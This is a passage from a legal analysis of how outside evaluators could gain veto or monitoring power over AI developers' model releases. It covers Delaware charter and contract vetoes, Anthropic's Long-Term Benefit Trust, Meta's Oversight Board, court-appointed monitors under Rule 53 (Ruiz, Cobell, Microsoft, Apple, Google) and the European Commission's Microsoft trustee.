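Section 350 of Delaware's corporation law suggests that the limit is deliberate. It applies to close corporations, which are companies with few owners and no publicly offered shares, and protects certain agreements that restrict their directors, including agreements with "a party not a stockholder", according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 350*. That phrase covers outsiders, and the legislature did not use it in section 122(18).

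The obvious fix is to make the evaluator a stockholder. Laster's *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?* treats a person who receives a stock option as a prospective stockholder, so even an option on one share might be enough. But the evaluator must also receive its veto in its capacity as a stockholder. A developer trying to escape the veto would argue that it granted the veto because of the evaluator's expertise in testing models, and that the share was a pretext. Stock also gives the evaluator a financial interest in the company it is checking. One ordinary share is too small to matter much, and a special share with no claim on profits would remove that interest.

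A better fix may be for someone other than the evaluator to sign the contract. The company's counterparty must be a stockholder, but section 122(18) lets the contract require the consent of "persons or bodies" who need not own stock. A developer could agree with one of its founders not to release certain models until a named evaluator consents. This fits the section's wording well, but the use is new and a court might resist it. The developer and the founder could also cancel the contract together, so the evaluator would need a term that lets it enforce the contract and requires its consent to any change.

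### Writing the veto into the charter

A charter avoids most of these difficulties. Section 141(a) lets a charter take a power from the board and give it to "such person or persons" as the charter names, who need not be directors or stockholders. Under section 102(d), a charter provision can also depend on outside facts, including a decision by any person or body, if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. A developer's charter could therefore bar the company from releasing a model above a stated level of capability until a named evaluator consents in writing, or until 30 days pass without an objection.

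The U.S. government has this type of veto over U.S. Steel, a Delaware company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a single "golden share" with rights set out in the company's charter. U.S. Steel needs the consent of the president or his designee to move its headquarters, change its name, close certain plants or take certain other actions. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration threatened to use those rights. A private evaluator could hold the same kind of share but wouldn't have a president's political power to back it up.

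If a developer breaks its charter by releasing a model, a stockholder can sue. Directors who knowingly broke the charter would also breach their duty of loyalty. An evaluator that owns no stock is in a weaker position to sue, because Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract between the company and its stockholders. If the evaluator held a special share, it would be a stockholder and could sue as one.

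Even an evaluator with a charter veto would need an injunction before a model's release, because winning in court afterwards may not help much. Delaware courts treat an act that the charter forbids as void. That works well for stock, since a judge can cancel shares that a company had no power to issue, but no judge can recall a model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.

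The veto could also expose the evaluator to lawsuits. When a charter uses section 141(a) to move a power from the board to somebody else, the board's duties move with it. Suppose an evaluator blocks a release for two months and the company loses billions in sales. Stockholders could argue that the evaluator had used a director's power and so owed them a director's duties. The evaluator could decently answer that refusing consent to one decision is much narrower than managing a company, but it would not want to be the first to test that argument in court. A careful charter would state what the evaluator owes and to whom, limit its liability as far as Delaware law allows, and require the company to pay its legal costs.

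The charter also has to protect the veto from later amendment. Ordinarily, the board proposes a change and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, so an evaluator without shares gets no vote. The charter could require a supermajority, but giving the evaluator a separate class of stock offers better protection, because the holders of a class generally vote separately on any amendment that would harm their special rights.

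A company can remove the veto without amending its charter by merging into an empty company whose charter lacks it. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave a class of preferred stockholders a separate vote on such a merger because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, stockholders whose charter lacked that kind of wording had no such vote. An evaluator should ask for the *Avatex* wording, and for similar protection if the company moves its incorporation to another state.

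### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders, so a board that postponed a profitable release purely to protect the public could invite a lawsuit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The company warns investors that pursuing it could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

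This gives a board good legal protection if it accepts an evaluator's warning, but the board has almost as much protection if it rejects one. Under section 365 of the corporation statute, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who read the evaluator's report, discuss it seriously and release the model anyway would usually meet that standard.

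Under section 367, only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, 2% of the company would cost roughly $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,100 shares. A wealthy critic or a group of small investors could therefore qualify, but they would still have to prove that the board's decision failed the lenient standard above.

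Neither an evaluator with no stock nor a person harmed by the model can bring this claim. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A public benefit corporation must report to stockholders on its stated purpose at least every two years, and its charter or bylaws can go further by requiring it to publish the report, use a third party's standard, or obtain a third party's certification. Such a clause would give a monitor a formal role in the company but no control over releases.

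### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's charter already gives an outside body substantial power over who sits on the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of five trustees, with backgrounds including AI safety and national security, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The stock has no claim on profits and generally lets the trust vote only to elect and remove certain directors.

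In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It now holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of seven.

None of this lets the trustees stop a release. Anthropic's prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also can't dismiss the chief executive.

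If Anthropic planned to release a model on Monday over an evaluator's objection, the trustees could urge the four directors they elected to stop it, and those four could outvote the other three. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect replacements. The new directors would need time to study the evidence. Their fiduciary duty would keep them from simply following the trustees' instructions, and they might end up agreeing with management.

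Over a longer period, electing directors is the greater power. A veto can only stop the decisions it covers, whereas a board majority can replace the chief executive, order more testing, change the budget or rewrite the release policy. An evaluator at Anthropic may get its best hearing from the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust had put on the board that April, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

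People have argued about who could weaken the trust since Anthropic first described it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could amend the trust with the stockholders or, until it gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's advisers presented this route as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that investors could use it to undo the trust.

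Anthropic's stock market listing gave the founders much more power. The first draft of its prospectus contained no special founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single Class F share, held by Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, so the chief executive does not control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares.

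Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees, which votes only on a narrow set of matters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That weakens the trust as an outside check, because these are the people it is supposed to oversee. But they would need more than the ordinary vote to change the trust's own rights, because the Class T share has separate conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The founders' 50.1% may therefore not be enough by itself.

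The founders' advantage could end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the number of founders in Founder LLC stays below three for 90 consecutive days. When the transition ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The trust would keep its right to elect directors, and Class A stockholders would decide other matters. The trust would then be harder to overrule, but it still couldn't veto a release.

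### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets outsiders overrule it, but only on small decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, rules on whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling unless doing so would break the law.

The Oversight Board's founding document is called a charter, but it is separate from Meta's certificate of incorporation. Meta set up a trust that owns the company running the board, and committed itself through published rules and agreements. Section 141(a) is unlikely to cause trouble, because a ruling on one post leaves Meta's directors free to run the business. A developer that used this structure for release decisions would give up far more control and couldn't assume that a court would treat it the same way.

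Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, although it can decline to contribute more once the money runs out. Meta chose the first trustees. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they ruled on a case. Changing the board's charter requires agreement from the trustees, Meta and a majority of the board. An AI evaluator would benefit from all of these protections.

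The board's binding power covers much less than its recommendations do. In June 2023 it ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as the order required, but declined to suspend him.

Meta also keeps control of the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticized Meta that April for making the changes hastily, but it had no power to block them. Similarly, an AI developer could let an evaluator decide whether a model had passed a test but keep the power to change the test. A charter veto therefore needs to either fix the definition of a covered model or require the evaluator's consent to change it.

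### Who could remove each power

| Power | What its holder can do about a release | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual veto | Refuse consent, if the term survives section 141(a) | The company, by ending the contract as its terms allow; a court, if a stockholder challenges it in time |
| Charter veto for an evaluator without stock | Refuse consent | The board and a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more |
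| Charter veto attached to a special share | Refuse consent | The board and stockholders, usually with the evaluator's own agreement as holder of the share |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect directors | Replace four of Anthropic's seven directors | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Oversight Board's power over posts | Nothing | Meta, by withholding future funding; otherwise Meta, the trustees and the board must agree |

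Anthropic's leaders could add a veto to the charter fairly quickly. The board would propose the amendment, and Founder LLC's 50.1% should be enough to win the ordinary stockholder vote, although the charter may also require other votes. The same people could later repeal the veto unless they had attached it to a protected share.

They would also have to expect a lawsuit. Legal 500 advises founders to settle questions of control in the charter before going public, because investors who bought under one set of rules often sue when a company changes them. Its example is the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders ended up in the Court of Chancery after trying to strengthen their control seven years after it went public. Public stockholders could argue that an evaluator's veto makes Anthropic's shares less valuable. The company would answer that its charter already stated that the board must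 weigh the public's interests against theirs.

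## Asking a court to impose a monitor

A federal court can put a monitor inside a company that objects, and can hold the company in contempt if it refuses to cooperate. But judges appoint monitors to enforce their own rulings, so a plaintiff generally has to win or settle a case first. Appeals courts have removed court appointees when trial judges gave them a judge's work or let them investigate without defined limits.

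### What has to happen first

A trial judge who wants an imposed monitor to survive an appeal usually has to get through five steps:

1. A plaintiff proves that the company broke the law, or the company consents.
2. The judge orders the company to do or stop doing particular things. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe those things in reasonable detail.
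3. The judge gives the monitor a defined task tied to that order.
4. The judge picks somebody impartial.
5. The judge reviews the monitor's findings and makes the decisions.

Most evaluators could not start this process themselves, because a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the law recognizes. A public authority often can, as California did when it sued OpenAI, and so can a competitor or customer with its own claim. If a developer shut out an evaluator in breach of contract, the evaluator could sue and ask for a special master to oversee its access. That might ease a judge's reluctance to supervise months of cooperation, but no AI evaluator appears to have tried it.

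The process is also slow. The Justice Department sued Apple over e-book prices in April 2012, and a monitor started work at Apple in October 2013. It sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and in May 2026 the committee overseeing the remedy still had two empty seats, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Someone trying to stop an imminent release needs a temporary restraining order first, and the court can appoint a monitor later.

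### Rule 53 before and after 2003

Rule 53 limits when a federal judge can hand work to a master, and the limit is older than the rule. According to the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, masters did mostly clerical work for much of the nineteenth century, but by the end of the century they routinely took evidence and made recommendations. The federal equity rules of 1912 restricted this by requiring an "exceptional condition" before a judge could refer a case to a master. Rule 53 kept that test when it took effect in 1938.

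The Supreme Court applied the test strictly in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). A trial judge had sent two complicated antitrust cases, with nearly 100 plaintiffs between them, to a master for trial. The Court thought their complexity was a good reason for an experienced judge to hear them personally. The reference mattered a great deal to the parties because, under the old rule, a judge in a trial without a jury had to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong.

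The old rule was of little use to a judge who wanted help after a trial. Its drafters had focused on masters who perform trial functions, according to the committee notes in ACAM's *Federal Rule 53*, but judges had since begun using masters both before and after trial. Many of those judges were trying to reform prisons, schools and hospitals, and they relied partly on their inherent powers, which a court has simply because it is a court.

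The 2003 amendment to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect that December, gave court-appointed monitors a firmer basis. A judge can now appoint a master if the parties consent, or for matters before or after trial that no available judge in the district can handle effectively and in good time. A monitor who checks compliance with a judgment normally falls under the post-trial power. A judge still needs an exceptional condition to have a master conduct a trial without a jury, except for an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages.

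The committee notes go further than the rule's text. They support using masters to police complex orders, particularly against a party that has resisted, and say this work may involve kinds of investigation that judges don't traditionally do. A plaintiff asking for a monitor should quote the notes.

The amended rule also protects the company. The judge must notify the parties and give them a chance to object, and either side can suggest candidates. The appointing order must state when, if ever, the master may talk privately with the judge or one of the parties, according to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*. The judge must also consider whether the likely expense is fair. If a party objects to the master's findings of fact, the judge normally decides those facts afresh, unless the parties have agreed to a more deferential review. The judge always decides questions of law afresh.

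A broadly worded order can technically satisfy the rule, but the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals advises judges to be specific so that the court, the master and the parties understand the job in the same way. Several of the appointments below failed because the job was too broad.

### Wide access with a narrow task

The master in *Ruiz v. Estelle* had far more access than any evaluator has at an AI developer. In 1980, Judge William Wayne Justice found conditions unconstitutional in the Texas prison system, which held more than 33,000 inmates in 22 units, sometimes four to a cell. He ordered extensive changes and appointed a master, Vincent Nathan, to see that the state made them. Nathan was a lawyer who had done similar work in Ohio and Georgia, and a team of monitors assisted him.

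Nathan could enter any prison without notice, read any record relevant to his work, interview staff and inmates in confidence, and demand written reports. He could also hold hearings and compel witnesses to attend. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ruiz v. Estelle* calls this authority sweeping. The state had to pay for all of his work, including his fee of $95 an hour, and Judge Justice made it deposit $150,000 at the start.

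Texas appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the appointment in 1982 because the order was complicated, the state had a record of resisting earlier orders, and the two sides' lawyers could barely work together. The court added that a judge can appoint someone to supervise a defendant's compliance without waiting for the defendant to disobey. It also found that Rule 53 had not taken away a court's inherent power to appoint a person to help carry out a remedy.

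Nathan's wide access was acceptable largely because Judge Justice had barred him from managing the prisons or giving orders to anyone there. Only the judge could punish disobedience.

Even so, the Fifth Circuit limited Nathan's powers. It barred him from hearing inmates' new complaints, because his job was to check compliance with an existing order, not to become "a roving federal district court". It also ruled that his findings could be presumed correct only if he had first held a hearing on the record, with notice to both sides. Judge Justice had let him file reports based on his private investigations and had not made clear that those reports would carry less weight.

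A monitor with Nathan's powers at an AI developer could read the safety test logs and interview engineers even if the company objected. If the monitor found that the developer had skipped a required test, it would report that to the judge. The developer could contest the finding at a hearing, and the judge would then decide whether to stop the release.

### Checking compliance or deciding the case

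Disputes about what a court order means are for the judge to decide. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, removed a special master for this reason in 1998.

Microsoft settled an antitrust case with a consent decree that restricted how it bundled other products with its Windows operating system but allowed it to develop "integrated products". In 1997, the Justice Department accused the company of breaking the decree by making computer manufacturers take its web browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, to take evidence and propose findings and legal conclusions.

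Microsoft had not agreed to this. Microsoft (1997) complained that the parties should have been able to examine a candidate's possible biases before the appointment, and cited several of Lessig's writings. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the choice, saying that Lessig knew both law and technology and that the case was urgent. On February 2, 1998, the D.C. Circuit halted Lessig's work while it considered the appeal (Microsoft, 1998).

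The Justice Department also argued that Lessig, the special master, was only overseeing compliance, which courts had long allowed masters to do. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (1998). The parties disputed whether Windows 95 and Internet Explorer were an integrated product, and whoever answered that question would decide who won. The court said Judge Jackson had given the parties "a surrogate judge" without their consent by leaving the question to Lessig.

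The judges also found that the technology did not justify the appointment, because the disputed words were in plain English and any uncertainty came from what the parties had meant by them. They vacated the reference to Lessig, so they never ruled on whether he was biased.

The 2003 amendment would probably not have saved Lessig's appointment, because a master's power over post-trial matters does not include deciding who wins. Suppose a decree forbids an AI developer from releasing any model with "dangerous cyber capabilities". A monitor could confirm that the developer had run the required tests, but the judge would have to settle any dispute about whether a model's score was "dangerous". A decree that named the tests and the passing scores would leave much less to dispute.

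Microsoft used mandamus, an order from a higher court that corrects a clear abuse of power by a lower one, to challenge the appointment before the case ended. A company that objects to a monitor can often get an early ruling this way, so an appointment with a basic flaw may not last long enough to be useful.

### The monitor in *Cobell v. Norton*

The D.C. Circuit's 2003 decision in *Cobell v. Norton* is the main authority against imposed monitors. The case concerned accounts in which the Interior Department holds money for individual Native Americans, mostly from the use of their land. About 300,000 people had accounts, but the department did not know exactly how many accounts existed or how much many of them should contain. The courts found that federal officials had breached their duties as trustees.

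In April 2001, trial judge Royce Lamberth appointed Joseph Kieffer as court monitor for at least a year, with both sides' consent. When the year was up, the department said it would consent again only if Lamberth narrowed the role. He accepted some of its conditions, rejected one that would have narrowed Kieffer's investigation, and reappointed him anyway.

In *Cobell v. Norton*, the appeals court reversed Kieffer's reappointment as monitor. Ginsburg (2003) wrote for the court that a trial court "does not have inherent power to appoint a monitor", or "at least not a monitor with the extensive duties the court assigned to Kieffer", when it acts "over a party's substantial objection". The government had objected that the appointment violated the separation of powers. Ginsburg called the holding narrow.

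Several facts made it narrow. Kieffer could review everything the department did to reform the accounts and report on anything else he considered relevant. He could talk privately with anyone involved, and the department had to give him access to its offices and employees and pay his fees. Ginsburg compared him to an inspector general, the kind of internal investigator many federal agencies have, except that Kieffer reported to a judge.

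Kieffer also had no detailed order to enforce. The trial court had declared that the department had breached its duties and sent the matter back for the department to fix, with quarterly progress reports. Kieffer therefore had to form his own view of what good reform would look like, whereas Nathan could compare what Texas did with a long list of specific requirements.

The objection also came from another branch of government. The department feared that Kieffer would interfere with its private policy discussions, which have some legal protection. The appeals court found that the department had a plausible basis for this fear, but did not decide whether it was justified.

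The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued the point poorly. They cited no authority for an inherent power to appoint a monitor, and Ginsburg had to bring up *Ruiz* himself. Instead, they argued that the department's consent in 2001 had been permanent and irrevocable. Ginsburg called that reading of the original order "absurd", since the order expressly let the parties object to an extension. Better arguments might have led to a less sweeping opinion, though probably the same result.

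### An investigator who became a judge

Kieffer lost a second post for a separate reason. In September 2002, Lamberth held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt and promoted Kieffer to "special master-monitor", with new powers over the exchange of evidence. Both sides accepted that the new post made him a judicial officer.

Federal law disqualifies a judicial officer whose impartiality a reasonable, informed person might question, even without proof of actual bias. Four days after his reappointment, Kieffer attended a heated meeting of Interior officials without the plaintiffs present and told the deputy secretary his concerns about the department's conduct. By then he had attended many internal meetings and had settled opinions about what the department should do. The appeals court held that he could not then take on a judge's role in the same dispute.

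The plaintiffs pointed out that Lamberth had approved the meeting and that the department had asked Kieffer to come. Neither fact helped them, because the problem was what Kieffer had learned there and the opinions he had formed.

An embedded evaluator could have the same problem. It might spend six months inside a developer, hear things in confidence and publish a critical report. If a court later needed a master to decide disputes about that developer's compliance, the evaluator would be a poor choice because of what it already knew, though that knowledge would make it a useful witness. A court could still appoint it as an observer if the order kept observing separate from deciding disputes.

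### The second attempt

Lamberth tried again in September 2003. This time he issued a long injunction and limited a new monitor's role in terms he copied almost word for word from the discussion of *Ruiz* in Ginsburg's opinion. The monitor could not manage the department, give orders or look into anything beyond compliance.

The D.C. Circuit struck down this appointment too. Williams (2004) explained for the court in *Cobell v. Norton* that most of the injunction was unlawful, so little remained for anyone to monitor. Lamberth had ordered the department to follow 16 general duties of a trustee, although he had found only specific breaches. An injunction that amounts to "obey the law" exposes a defendant to contempt for any future violation, even one unrelated to the original case.

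However, Williams said that Lamberth would have the usual freedom to appoint a master if the case produced specific duties tied to specific violations. Williams added that a monitor who only observed might also be suitable where the remedy is complex, compliance is hard to measure, or outsiders have a limited view of the defendant's conduct. An AI developer's handling of unreleased models would meet all three conditions.

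### What *Cobell* means for a private company

*Cobell* does not let a private company block a court-imposed monitor simply by objecting. A company isn't a branch of government, so it can't claim that a monitor violates the separation of powers. It would have to rely on weaker objections, such as cost, disruption, trade secrets or the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. A judge can usually address those by limiting what the monitor sees or publishes.

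Rule 53 has also changed since the 2003 appeal, which the court decided in July, five months before the new version took effect. Once the department withheld its consent, Lamberth had only a claim of inherent power to support Kieffer's reappointment. A judge who now appoints a monitor to check compliance with a detailed judgment can rely on the rule instead.

But part of the reasoning applies to any defendant, including a company. Ginsburg objected that Kieffer had an investigator's and prosecutor's role unknown to the American system, in which the opposing parties are supposed to find the evidence. He also wrote that when a party refuses consent for a reason that isn't frivolous, a court and its agents must keep to their accustomed judicial role. A developer could quote that line against any monitor with a general mandate to look into AI safety.

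*Cobell* binds only federal courts in Washington, D.C. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, where judges can treat it as persuasive but don't have to follow it. Those judges also have a local example that is more favorable to imposing a monitor. In 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Google to open up its Android app store after the game developer Epic Games won an antitrust case. His injunction set up a three-person committee to handle technical disputes. Each company would choose one member, and those two would choose the third. The companies could take anything the committee failed to resolve back to the judge. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the injunction in 2025.

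### Violations without a monitor

A judge can find serious wrongdoing and still refuse to appoint a monitor. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. But she refused the Justice Department's request to appoint outside officers to investigate the companies' compliance and rule on disputes about it.

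Kessler refused, relying on *Cobell* and on the constitutional limits on delegating a judge's powers. The D.C. Circuit left her decision in place in 2009. This is the best evidence that *Cobell* can protect private companies as well as the government. The tobacco companies had a much worse record than the Interior Department, but the proposed officers would have had investigative and decision-making powers at least as troubling as Kieffer's.

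She relied on disclosure instead, ordering the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking, keep their internal documents open to the public and give the government detailed marketing data. After years of further litigation over their wording, the statements began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than 11 years after her ruling. A monitor might not have sped this up, because the companies were contesting the order itself.

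Judge Joel Cohen had more practical reasons for declining to appoint a monitor for the National Rifle Association in 2024. New York's attorney general had sued the gun-rights group over its leaders' misuse of its money, and a jury found that its longtime head, Wayne LaPierre, had cost it millions of dollars. Cohen barred LaPierre from paid office there for 10 years, but he expected a monitor to be costly and disruptive without bringing enough benefit. He was also concerned about government intrusion into an organization that exists largely to advocate political views.

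Cohen sits in a New York state court, so Rule 53 didn't apply, but federal judges weigh similar considerations. A monitor is meant to prevent future violations, and by the time of the ruling LaPierre had resigned and the association had begun to change how it ran itself. An AI developer facing a lawsuit could similarly argue that a monitor is unnecessary because it has already admitted evaluators. Voluntary access might therefore make a court less willing to impose a stronger monitor, even if that access gave the evaluators few rights.

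### Apple's monitor

In the e-books case, Apple fought its monitor from the beginning and lost. In July 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that the company had conspired with five publishers to raise e-book prices. She ordered an outside monitor for two years, with the option to extend, and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

Bromwich's task was fairly small. He had to judge whether Apple's antitrust policies and training, as they stood 90 days after his appointment, were reasonably designed to prevent violations. He asked almost immediately to meet directors and senior executives, and Apple objected that he was starting too early and investigating too broadly.

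Apple also objected to the cost. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, his firm added a 15% administrative fee, and his first bill, for about two weeks, came to $138,432. Nathan's $95 an hour in Texas would have been roughly $240 by then, after inflation. Apple could easily afford the bill, but a judge has to consider whether the expense is reasonable, and disputes about money gave the company another way to slow the monitoring.

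Apple asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, to suspend the monitorship. In February 2014, the court refused, but only on a narrow reading of Bromwich's powers, which the government accepted. That reading ruled out much of what Apple had feared. Bromwich could demand documents and interviews relevant to his review of Apple's compliance program, but he could not investigate whether Apple's employees were breaking antitrust law.

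In May 2015, the same court upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich. The judges were uneasy about one of Apple's complaints, that he had filed a sworn statement supporting the government in the dispute over his own role. A monitor who works for the court shouldn't become one party's witness against the other, even if the company has provoked him. The judges did not think this required his removal.

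Cote ended the monitorship that October on the Justice Department's recommendation. The department said Apple had put a meaningful compliance program in place, although its relationship with Bromwich had been difficult throughout. Apple's resistance delayed the monitor's work and somewhat narrowed its scope, but the company eventually put in place most of what the order required.

### Google's technical committee

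The most relevant example for AI developers is the ongoing Google search case. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized internet search. His 2025 judgment let Google keep its Chrome browser but required it to share some search data and results with qualified competitors, including AI companies. A technical committee oversees this sharing. Its members need expertise in subjects such as software engineering, AI and data security, and can't have recent ties to Google or its competitors.

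The committee's appointment has the features that Kieffer's lacked. A court had found a violation after a trial, the judgment sets specific duties, and checking those duties requires technical knowledge that a judge doesn't have. The committee advises Mehta, who makes the decisions.

On November 16, 2026, the committee told Mehta that Google could share search results with AI companies while blocking the use of those results for "grounding", which means feeding them to a model so that it bases its answers on them. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) describes the committee as appointed by the Justice Department. Google might use that appointment to question the committee's independence, although the department must work within Mehta's judgment.

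Most of the conflict so far has been about scope and information. In June 2026, Mehta ruled that Google couldn't see everything that would-be rivals submit to the committee (Koenig, 2026, *Judge Limits Google's Access To Search Rival's Data*). Google then complained that the enforcers were demanding more than the judgment required (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Apple made the same complaint about Bromwich.

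The committee would end if Google overturned the finding that it broke the law, because the judgment that the committee depends on would also be overturned. Google has appealed that finding, and the enforcers have appealed because they consider the remedies too weak, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026.

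Google also asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May 2026 because no sharing was close enough to harm Google yet. The enforcers must give the court 45 days' notice before any sharing starts, and Google can then ask again, Business Standard reported. An order covering AI models could similarly require the developer to give notice before each release, and the monitor could use the notice period to report to the judge.

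### A checklist for an imposed monitor

A plaintiff or judge drafting the appointment should check the following points:

- **Basis:** The judge has found a specific violation, or the company has consented in writing. If it consented, the order states when that consent ends and whether the judge can extend the appointment over an objection.
- **Order:** The judgment contains duties that somebody can measure, such as running a named test before release. A general duty to develop AI safely is too vague.
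- **Need:** The judge has explained why ordinary reports from the company won't do, for example because it has resisted earlier orders or because outsiders can't see its conduct.
- **Task:** Each of the monitor's duties relates to a provision of the judgment. Access can be wide if the task is narrow.
- **Authority:** The appointment cites Rule 53 and follows its procedure, and does not rest on inherent power alone.
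- **Decisions:** The monitor can inspect, question, report and recommend. The judge interprets the order, resolves disputes and decides whether to block a release.
- **Impartiality:** The monitor has no stake in the outcome, has disclosed past work for either side, and will not later judge a dispute that it investigated.
- **Private conversations:** The order states whom the monitor may talk to alone and what it must put on the record.
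- **Cost:** The order sets rates, a budget and a quick way to contest bills.
- **Review:** Both sides can challenge the monitor's findings at a hearing before the judge relies on them.

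## Installing a monitor through a regulator or a settlement

A regulator can put pressure on a company without first winning a lawsuit, so it can sometimes install a monitor sooner than a court could. But it has only the powers that legislation gives it. If those powers don't include imposing a monitor, the company has to agree to one, which is why most of the monitors below come from settlements.

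### The trustee the European Commission could not impose

In March 2004, the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding technical information that rival makers of server software needed to work with Windows, and by selling Windows only with its own media player included. The Commission fined Microsoft about €497 million and ordered it to share the information and offer a version of Windows without the player. Checking compliance would take technical skill, so the Commission also gave Microsoft 30 days to propose a monitoring scheme that included an independent trustee.

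The trustee's main job was to give opinions on whether Microsoft was complying. The Commission or a competitor could ask for an opinion, and the trustee could also start work on his own initiative. Microsoft would have to give him access to its documents, premises, staff and source code, and pay all his costs. He could not fine Microsoft or order it to do anything.

Microsoft challenged the whole decision. In *Microsoft Corp. v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), the Court of First Instance ruled against it on both abuses and the fine but in its favor on the trustee. The Commission had argued that the challenge on the trustee was premature because it had only invited a proposal. The judges answered that the order was binding because Microsoft risked recurring fines if it failed to make a suitable proposal. They added that the Commission would not have needed to issue an order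 if it had wanted a voluntary scheme.

The main problem was delegation. Under Regulation 17, the EU competition law then in force, the Commission could demand information from companies and inspect their premises, and companies could challenge those demands in court. The Commission accepted that it couldn't hand these powers to a private person, but denied that it had done so. The court disagreed because the trustee would be independent of both Microsoft and the Commission. He could demand access without going through the Commission, and his work had no end date. The Commission could not make Microsoft grant a trustee powers that the Commission had no right to give him.

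The court also found nothing in Regulation 17 that let the Commission charge a company for policing it. The judges reasoned that enforcement should not depend on whether the company under scrutiny is willing or able to pay. Anthropic's payments to Accenture raise a similar concern, although private parties can agree to a fee without a regulation authorizing it.

The ruling left the Commission a lawful way to get nearly the same expertise by hiring and paying its own outside expert and passing on whatever it obtained through its own investigative powers. Microsoft had said that it would not object to a trustee who advised the Commission on technical questions, provided that the Commission appointed its own expert for the purpose. The difference is that the Commission would demand the documents itself and answer to a court for doing so.

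By the time of the ruling, the Commission's trustee had been working for almost two years. Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, reported in late 2005 that Microsoft's technical documentation was "totally unfit" for its purpose, and in July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €280.5 million for failing to comply. In March 2009 the Commission stopped using a full-time trustee and said it would call on technical consultants as needed. After ordering Google to change its shopping search results in 2017, it similarly advertised a contract worth up to €10 million for outside experts to help check Google's compliance. The EU's AI Act now expressly lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate AI models on its behalf.

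### Trustees that companies accept

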